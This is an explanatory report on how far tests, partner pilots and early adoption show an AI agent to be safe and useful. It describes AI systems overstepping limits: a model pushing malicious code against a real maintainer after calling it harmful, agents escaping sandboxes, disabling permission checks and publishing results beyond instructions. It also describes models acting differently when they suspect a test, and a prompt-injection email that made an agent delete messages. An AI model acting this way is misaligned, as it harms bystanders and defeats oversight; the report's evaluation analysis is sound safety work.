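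In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the original run and stopped it just before the model submitted its malicious code. They then edited the notes the model was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator without internet access then supplied the replies, so nobody was at risk.

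After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every run. With a further section instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. An agent's answer about what it should do is therefore poor evidence of what it will do, so a tester has to give the invoice agent the chance to pay an unverified supplier to find out whether it would.

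In a broader test, the researchers ran eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to anyone outside that target.

| Developer | Model | Runs that reached an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
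| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models did much better after Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, attempted delivery in about 1 run in 300. But suspicion that the exercise was an alignment test was also much more common in the newer Claude models' runs than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2%.

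The improvement in newer models has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained them to respect limits better, in which case they should also behave better in production. Or they may have become better at recognising this kind of test, which would make the low rates weaker evidence of how they behave when they don't suspect one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

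When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an email account. The newer models' reasoning could reflect better values or a suspicion that their values were being tested. In the replay, suspicion of an alignment test generally led models not to attack, which suggests that this suspicion accounts for at least part of the change.

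GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its main stated reason was also practical difficulty, so it might attempt delivery where an attack was easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text limit before the exercise ended.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because its 32% could be too high. In 89% of runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, and a model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely than it would on the actual internet. A model can therefore look worse than it is if it believes its surroundings are simulated, or better if it believes someone is testing its conduct.

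### Telling the two explanations apart

Reporting results separately for runs in which the model suspected a test and runs in which it didn't can help show whether a lower attack rate comes from better training or from the model recognising tests. Suppose an old model attacks in 60 of 100 runs and never suspects a test. A new model suspects a test in 90 of 100 runs and attacks in none of those, but attacks in 6 of the other 10. The overall attack rate has fallen from 60% to 6%, but the rate when the model suspects nothing is still 60%. If the new model had attacked in none of those 10 runs, better training would be the more plausible explanation, though 10 runs would be too few to be sure.

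This comparison has weaknesses, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and the runs that arouse no suspicion may also be the ones with the least temptation. A stronger experiment would add an obviously artificial detail, such as a fake web address, to a random selection of otherwise identical runs. If the attack rate stayed the same while suspicion rose, awareness would have little effect on behaviour.

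Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic examines transcripts of its automated behaviour tests with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

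The essay criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness occurs but giving little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour, or even whether it makes the model more or less careful. A customer would need that estimate. If awareness occurred in 43% of transcripts but only made the model add a polite remark, the test results would still be informative, but they would be much too optimistic if it stopped the model from cheating. cheema's preferred goal is evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, so it wouldn't matter how easily the model recognised a sandbox.

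Observing an agent in production is the most direct way to learn how it behaves there. But this is slow, since situations that tempt it to misbehave may be rare. Any misconduct observed this way has also already happened outside the sandbox, where its consequences are real.

### More realistic tests and their limits

AISI has made some progress in making the test environment more realistic. Its simulator builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the users and supplies the tool results for another. Souly and colleagues found that Petri's simulations often contained suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They studied the requests Claude Code sends and built a version with Claude Code's tools and a similar way of managing long conversations. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the two versions, it judged the original more test-like 74% of the time.

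Part of the improvement may be a selection effect. The model running the test can go back and try another approach when it notices that the target is suspicious, so the final version of a conversation may be one where the testing model missed the target's suspicion. Souly and colleagues think this effect is small with current models.

A better simulator can't do much when the task itself looks like a test. An invoice agent asked to move a million dollars to a new account, with nobody watching, has reason to suspect a test because such requests are rare in real work. Testers can make the task less dramatic, but then they learn less about the extreme case. Models are also getting better at recognising simulations. By October, GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the replay.

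A model can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real person as part of the exercise. The researchers therefore recommend treating sandbox misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real. An invoice agent that deletes a supplier because it thinks the ledger is a copy could make the same mistake with the real ledger.

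Companies can remove many of the clues without adding risk. A ledger called "SANDBOX_TEST", suppliers named after cartoon characters and invoices for exactly $1,000 all make a test obvious. Separation from production depends on keys and network rules, which work equally well if the copied ledger has an ordinary name, as long as the people using it can tell it from the real one. A forged invoice is also a better test if it arrives among fifty genuine ones than if it arrives alone.

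## What can testing with selected partners show about safety?

Testing with selected partners is good for discovering kinds of failure that a vendor had not thought of, but poor for showing that failures are rare. A single case proves that an agent can fail in a particular way. To show that it does so less than once in 10,000 tasks, a vendor needs about 30,000 tasks without that failure, and more if many of them come from the same partner.

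A pilot of the invoice agent might reveal a new kind of failure within a week. For example, one partner might have a supplier that bills in both euros and Swiss francs, and the agent might enter francs as euros. The vendor doesn't need statistics to know that it must fix this. But if every partner reports a month without failures, the vendor may overestimate how much that shows about the agent's safety.

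### Finding failures nobody expected

OpenAI first gave its own staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and monitored what the model did. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it.

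The tests had missed this partly because OpenAI had designed them for shorter tasks. Many of its safeguards also checked one action at a time, and a series of steps that each pass can still lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then restored limited access.

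This is strong evidence that limited use can reveal gaps in a company's tests. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but a model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but outsiders can't calculate a failure rate without the number of tasks in those weeks.

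Even with access restricted to staff, the model's actions had some effects outside the company. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it published them on a public website. The Next Web's *OpenAI's maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the policy analyst Nathan Calvin was glad OpenAI had written about the failures but thought its calm tone was wrong, given what the model had made public.

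Outside partners find unexpected failures too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. A single report shows that the model could do this, but not how often it would.

Partners can find problems that a vendor misses because they bring their own records, software and habits. Their work is also real, so it gives an agent fewer signs that it is being tested.

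### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing at every task, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. A long record without failures would be very unlikely if p were high, so such a record limits how high p could plausibly be.

By convention, that limit is the failure rate p at which a clean record over n tasks would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen tasks the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI for robots and other machines, gives the limit as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

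| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 |

A vendor whose agent has completed 1,000 tasks without failing therefore can't rule out 3,000 failures in the next million. The limit is not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one pilot in twenty would finish without a failure.

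By the same arithmetic, a pilot can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure in a 1,000-task pilot is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%.

If one of 1,000 tasks fails, the upper limit rises to about 0.47%. The vendor may fix the fault, but it can't then drop the failure and report 999 clean tasks. The fix produces a slightly different agent, which may have new faults, so the count should restart from zero.

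Published safety results sometimes rest on very few trials. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), staff gave the agent eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. By the formula, eight passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The agent also passed all ten manual tests of whether it would refuse to make important decisions, such as those about housing or credit, based on sensitive personal data. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Both sets consist of hard cases, so the failure rate in everyday use could be much lower, but these results don't measure it.

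Any failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out for language models. For the invoice agent, a vendor might count only wrong payments, or also entries in the wrong expense category. The vendor should choose a definition before the pilot starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the lower failure rate.

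### Tasks from one partner count for less

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent trials, but tasks from one partner are not independent because they involve the same suppliers, settings and staff. If the agent reads a supplier's invoices correctly in the first week, another 50 invoices from that supplier add little evidence. If the agent misreads a partner's unusual tax code, it may fail on every invoice with that code.

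A common correction divides the total number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the equivalent number of independent tasks. Here m is the number of tasks per partner and ρ (rho) is the within-partner correlation. The correlation is 0 if results from one partner are no more alike than results from different partners, and 1 if all of a partner's tasks succeed or fail together.

Suppose 50 partners each run 200 tasks without a failure, and the correlation between results from the same partner is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95, so the 10,000 tasks provide about as much information as 913 independent tasks. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%. In a million tasks, that means up to about 3,300 failures instead of 300.

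The number of partners therefore matters a great deal. Each pilot below has 10,000 clean tasks and a correlation of 0.05.

| Partners | Tasks per partner | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 200 | 10.95 | 913 | 0.33% |
| 500 | 20 | 1.95 | 5,128 | 0.058% |

A longer pilot can't make up for having few partners. With 50 partners and a correlation of 0.05, the equivalent number of independent tasks never exceeds 1,000 (50 divided by 0.05), even if each partner runs a million tasks. A vendor that wants a lower limit has to recruit more partners, preferably with different suppliers and software.

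These figures are approximate because the design effect is meant for measuring the precision of an average across groups of similar size, not for a record with no failures. The vendor also has to assume a correlation, since a pilot without failures can't show whether failures cluster. For the 50 partners, a correlation of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.09%, while 0.2 gives 1.2%. The vendor could base its assumption on how a minor, more frequent error, such as a wrong invoice date, clusters among partners.

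The same problem arises in laboratory tests. OpenAI warns that its method of repeating a small set of problems can make results look more precise than they are, because it captures the model's randomness but not all the differences between problems. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* used 9,000 outputs per model from only 90 prompts. Its error bars for one part of the experiment reflect the variation between prompts. A vendor should similarly consider the variation between partners.

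### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A vendor can learn more from each test case by running it many times. If the agent rejects a forged invoice once, its chance of accepting that invoice might be one in ten or one in a million. Running the invoice 1,000 times would distinguish between the two.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method built on this idea. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. This probability is very low for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger, so a small test can help predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

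The calculation uses the negative logarithm of the elicitation probability, −log p, which gets smaller as a query becomes more dangerous. For the most dangerous queries, −log p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose a vendor tests the invoice agent on 1,000 forged invoices. The most dangerous invoice in every 100 fools the agent 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous in 1,000 fools it 1% of the time. −log p therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase in the number of invoices reduces it by another third, it falls to 3.1 and then 2.0. The worst invoice in 10,000 is therefore forecast to fool the agent about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

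Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether a risk is negligible or serious, but if the forecast is one failure in 10,000, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. In a broader set of forecasts of the most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

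They also used it to forecast whether models would choose power-seeking or self-protective answers when given various roles. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but they were about multiple-choice answers, not actions.

The method assumes that later queries will be like those in the test and that attackers won't adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. The forecasts depend on the ten most dangerous queries in the sample, so they can vary from one sample to another.

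A partner pilot can help with the first assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest using records of past use or a small beta test to make the test queries realistic. With the partners' permission, a vendor could collect their invoices and have the agent process each invoice hundreds of times in a sandbox. This would cost more for an agent than for a chatbot, because each run is a whole job with many steps and the vendor would have to reset the sandbox to the same state before each run.

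Other researchers are trying to find very rare failures with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too much computing power. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model begin many answers, then repeatedly shift computing power to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in the failure. Their method gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. But a better estimate for a given set of prompts doesn't show that customers will send similar prompts.

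### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic announced a 1,000-user pilot of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome (since renamed Claude in Chrome), on 26 August 2025. Browser agents are exposed to prompt injection because anyone who can put text on a web page or send an email may be able to get instructions to the agent.

*Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested the agent before the pilot with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in a mode where the agent could act without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one attack that succeeded without the safeguards, an email claimed that the user needed to delete messages for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking.

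Even at 11.2%, about one attack in nine worked. Counting each of the 123 cases once would give that figure a 95% range of roughly 7% to 18%, but many cases shared a scenario, so the actual range would be wider.

Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%, but Anthropic did not give the number of cases with that result. The smallest set that could produce 35.7% has 14 cases, with five successful attacks. If the set were that small, a result of 0% would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 19%.

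Anthropic extended access to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its other paid plans in December. In 2026 it made the product generally available to paying customers. It also changed its attack tests during this period, so the results do not show a single trend.

| Period | Attack test | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version, without new safeguards | 23.6% |
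| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Sonnet 4, older safeguards | 10.7% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
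| 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |
| 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 5, current safeguards | 0% |

A low attack success rate shows only that an agent resists the attacks in that test. With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks in that month's test and 16.7% in the later one, which used different attacks. Anthropic had also changed some test settings and its grading method, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference.

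The newest models resist known attacks better than the pilot version did. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired a test from the pilot because none of its attacks worked on three recent models, even without the extra safeguards. On a stronger test without those safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5. With the current safeguards, no attacks worked against Opus 5, and the few that still worked against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

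Anthropic's user guidance, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test of known techniques, but adds that the risk "is not zero". The same caution applies to Opus 5, although The Decoder reports that no attack worked on it in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users will face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the rule of three with 95% confidence. The sample is not random, because real attackers look for whatever still works.

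### What the 1,000 users could and could not reveal

Anthropic ran the pilot because its internal tests could not reproduce real browsing. It planned to use the findings to train its models and the filters that screen for attacks, and to design better permission controls. Even one unfamiliar attack would have been useful for these purposes.

The choice of participants made the pilot safer but less representative. Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose computers were not set up for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work. It advised them to start with websites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones, and it blocked some high-risk categories, including financial services. Choosing testers this way creates selection bias, an error that occurs when the people who test a product differ from its later users. This bias distorts measurements of an agent's benefits as well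 as its safety.

The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 careful users each give the agent 200 tasks, and it meets an attack once in every 100,000 tasks. The pilot would include about two attacks. If 11.2% of attacks succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.22. The chance of having none is about 80%, so the agent would probably look perfectly safe in the pilot despite being vulnerable.

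Suppose the vendor then releases the agent, unchanged since the pilot, to a million ordinary users, who also give it 200 tasks each but send it to less trustworthy sites. If the agent meets an attack once in every 10,000 tasks, it will face 20,000 attacks, and about 2,240 will succeed.

Anthropic has also given the agent more authority since the pilot. Acting without approval was an experimental option during the pilot but is now the default in the main side panel, with an automatic check on each action. The agent can also visit financial sites with the user's permission. The pilot provided little evidence about either use. Anthropic still strongly advises customers against using the agent to manage financial accounts, handle medical information or open work accounts that hold sensitive company data.

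The announcements of wider access rely on attack tests rather than a count of the attacks that pilot users encountered. This is sensible, because such a count would have shown very little about how likely an attack is to succeed. The pilot's contribution is easier to see in the tests. Anthropic keeps a growing library of successful attacks for training, drawn partly from real-world monitoring.

### Attackers who have not arrived yet

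Criminals have little reason to study an agent that only 1,000 people use, especially if those people don't give it access to their bank accounts. Their interest grows with the number of users and the value of what the agent can access. If a pilot has no security incidents, the reason may be that no competent attacker targeted the agent.

The rule of three doesn't help here because it applies only when the failure rate stays the same, and an attacker can try to raise that rate by repeating whatever nearly worked. Even an attacker who learns nothing, using a method that works on average once in 1,000 attempts, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once by sending 1,000 emails, which costs almost nothing.

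Attacks with several stages are harder to judge. To steal money from the invoice agent's owner, a fraudster may have to get a forged invoice past the mail filter, have the agent create a supplier record, persuade an employee to unblock the record and get a payment approved. The chance of success depends partly on whether the fraudster has to start again after each failure.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters, when testing whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent tries each step ten times from a prepared starting point without succeeding. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the agent could make at least 169 attempts at individual steps in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might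 exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps the steps it has completed, it could make only 10.

The fraudster may be closer to the second case, since a supplier record the agent created on Monday will still be there on Tuesday. Both answers also assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test. The test can't check that assumption, and it would be false for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

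A vendor can make up for some of this by recruiting people to attack the agent. Anthropic reports that human security researchers consistently find more inventive attacks than automated systems do. It has also used a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. These testers are more skilled and motivated than ordinary pilot users. Their results show how an agent performs under attack, but they don't show how often customers will be attacked.

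Outsiders also look for weaknesses that a vendor's tests may not cover. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that malicious browser extensions could manipulate several companies' agents, including Claude in Chrome. A low success rate for instructions hidden in web pages gives little assurance against attacks through extensions.

### Failures that nobody reports

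Partners can report only the failures they notice. If the invoice agent enters an amount twice, a clerk may not find the error until the supplier's statement arrives, a month after the pilot has ended. A successful prompt injection may be harder to spot, because the injected instructions can be invisible to the user and the agent may still finish the requested task. Anthropic asks Chrome users to report odd behaviour through the feedback options, but these reports will miss attacks that look normal to the user.

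Under-reporting raises the upper limit on the failure rate, because the limit has to be divided by the share of failures that partners report. If partners notice and report one failure in five, 1,000 tasks without a report are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%, rather than 0.3%. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, the absence of reports puts no limit on its rate, however many tasks they run.

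A vendor can estimate the reporting rate by planting errors. It could add 20 wrong entries to a partner's test ledger, with a manager's agreement, and count how many the staff report. If they report only four, a month without complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The test would probably overestimate how well staff detect subtle attacks, because a wrong total is easier to notice than the fact that a supplier list has been copied.

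Reviewing logs is a better way to find failures than relying on users to notice them. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with the permission checks turned off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model was trying to complete the user's task, so a busy user might well have been satisfied with the result. A failure that happens once in 10,000 outputs would also be easy to miss in a small pilot. Monitoring can miss failures too, so the true rate may be higher than 0.01%.

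Partners may also have reasons to keep quiet. A company that let an agent leak customer data may tell its lawyers before the vendor. An employee who approved a bad payment without reading it may prefer to correct it without telling anyone. Partners who hope for early access to the next product might soften their complaints, and others may lose patience and stop using the agent. If the vendor counts only users who are still active at the end, it will leave out some of the people with the worst experiences.

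Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn. The terms of Microsoft's early access previews, for example, may prevent a partner that finds a weakness from warning other customers. But there are good reasons for some secrecy. A partner's logs may contain personal data, and OpenAI withheld details of the attacks on ChatGPT Agent to avoid giving future attackers a guide.

A vendor can publish numbers without publishing methods. For its November 2025 test, Anthropic gave success rates and sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result, but didn't publish the attacks. For a partner pilot, the useful details are the number of partners and tasks, the definition of a failure, the number of failures, and the share of tasks whose logs someone checked. A prospective customer can use these to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. A statement that 50 partners tested the agent "without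 major incidents" gives only the number of partners.

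## What can early adoption show about an agent's usefulness?

Early adoption shows that some organisations thought an agent was worth trying. It is much weaker evidence that the agent saves them time or money, and almost no evidence that it is safe. A vendor can learn more by measuring these partners' work, and more still by comparing work done with the agent to similar work done without it.

### From a signature to a controlled comparison

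The table ranks six kinds of evidence a partner programme can produce about the invoice agent, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A signature | The partner thought a trial was worth its cost | Curiosity, a discount, or a wish to influence the product |
| A testimonial | The agent helped at least one partner | The vendor chose its happiest partner |
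| Continued use | Users would rather keep the agent than give it up | The agent is free, or a manager expects people to use it |
| Self-reported time saved | Users believe the agent saves time | Users misjudge how long the work would have taken |
| Measured output | The partner handled more invoices, or made fewer errors, than before | New staff, a quiet month or other new software |
| Comparison with a control group | The agent caused the difference at these partners | Chance, if the groups are small or differed from the start |

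A company can sensibly sign up to test an agent it expects to fail. Suppose a trial costs a wholesaler $5,000 in staff time, and an agent that worked would be worth $50,000. If the agent has a 20% chance of working, the trial has an expected net value of 0.2 × $50,000 − $5,000, or $5,000. Signing up is therefore weak evidence that the agent is useful. It is even weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because the wholesaler may have agreed only on condition that the agent stayed in a sandbox.

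It is debatable whether testimonials or continued use are stronger evidence that an agent is useful. A good testimonial describes what the agent did, which a usage figure can't, but the vendor chooses which testimonials to publish, whereas it can count usage for every partner.

Usage figures depend heavily on who counts as a user, as trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot show. Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, mostly drafts and summarises. It is therefore less of an agent than the invoice agent, but measuring its benefits raises the same problems. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports adoption of around 80% across 12 British public bodies, counting anyone who had used Copilot in the previous 30 days. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from one of the 12, the Department for Business and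 Trade, reports that about 30% of licence holders there used it on an average working day. *Evaluation findings*, on an Australian government trial, reports that 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot but only one in three used it daily.

### An energy programme with flattering early results

Even a perfect comparison at every partner would show only how useful the agent is to those partners. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) measured how much early adopters can differ from later ones in an energy-saving programme from the American company Opower. Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and suggested ways to reduce it. Fifty-eight electricity companies ran the programme as 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households, and the letters were much the same everywhere.

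The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites, but by an average of 1.26% at the next 101, about a quarter less. The early trials covered 508,000 households, so a small sample does not explain the gap.

Allcott used two standard methods to adjust the early results for differences between households, such as home size and electric heating. The predictions for the later sites were still too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about one third and one half. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

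Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 electricity companies and went ahead with those that agreed, without selecting them to get a good result. But companies in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Many companies started with households that used a lot of electricity, and so had more to cut, and added others later. For-profit companies, whose customers tended to respond less, mostly waited for results from elsewhere.

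Software vendors recruit early partners in a similar way, so the same bias is likely. Suppose one in five potential customers for the invoice agent receives neat electronic invoices and would save ten hours a week, while the others receive mostly scans and would save two. The average saving across all customers would be 3.6 hours (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). If four in five early partners have neat invoices, the average in the pilot will be 8.4 hours (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2). A vendor that recorded the type of invoice could correct for this. But Allcott's corrections failed, which is a reason to doubt that the vendor will have recorded every difference that matters.

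The size of Opower's gap doesn't apply to software, so a buyer shouldn't just take a quarter off a vendor's figures. Later customers could even benefit more than early partners. An agent may improve between the pilot and general availability, whereas Opower's letters changed little. Early partners may also have already automated much of their invoice work, which would leave the agent less to save than at a company where clerks type everything. Allcott raises the same possibility for innovative organisations in general.

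Employees can ignore an agent, so a software pilot may overrepresent keen staff as well as keen companies. Opower mostly avoided this selection within its sample because households received the letters unless they opted out, and only about 0.6% did so in the first year.

### What programmers believed and what a trial measured

People can be wrong about whether a tool saves them any time. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers from large projects with publicly available code, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly all of them whether AI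 was allowed. When it was, most programmers used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

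The programmers timed their own tasks, so the measured result also relied on self-reports. But recording how long a task took is easier than judging how long it would have taken without AI. Random assignment let the researchers estimate the time without AI from other tasks.

The 19% slowdown is out of date. It was measured with models that are now several generations old, used by experts who knew their projects very well and had less to gain from help. The trial is still useful evidence about self-reports, because the programmers' belief about how the models affected their speed differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points.

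METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the real effect.

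The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

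This selection probably made AI look less useful than it was, the opposite of what happened at Opower. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the results will show no saving. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably speed developers up materially, although the trial can't show by how much.

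The developers' refusal to give up AI is a strong form of continued use, and it shows that they valued the tools. But the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down. Such a tool may make the work less tiring, for instance, which is a real benefit but different from the time savings a vendor advertises.

### Why three Copilot trials had different headlines

Three British evaluations of Copilot, including the two already mentioned, began in the autumn of 2024 and reached different main findings. The third, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared users with staff who had no licence. The evaluations overlap because both departments also took part in the Government Digital Service's trial.

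| Evaluation | Licences | Responses from users | Comparison group | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | 7,115 survey replies | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 diaries | Small groups only, for interviews and observed tasks | 72% satisfied, but no evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 1,716 survey replies | 2,535 staff without licences | 19 minutes saved a day |

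The Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day. It then averaged the midpoints, counting the highest category as 60 minutes, and got 26 minutes. Only 36% of licence holders replied. If the rest had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but the survey data don't rule it out, nor do they show whether respondents judged their savings correctly.

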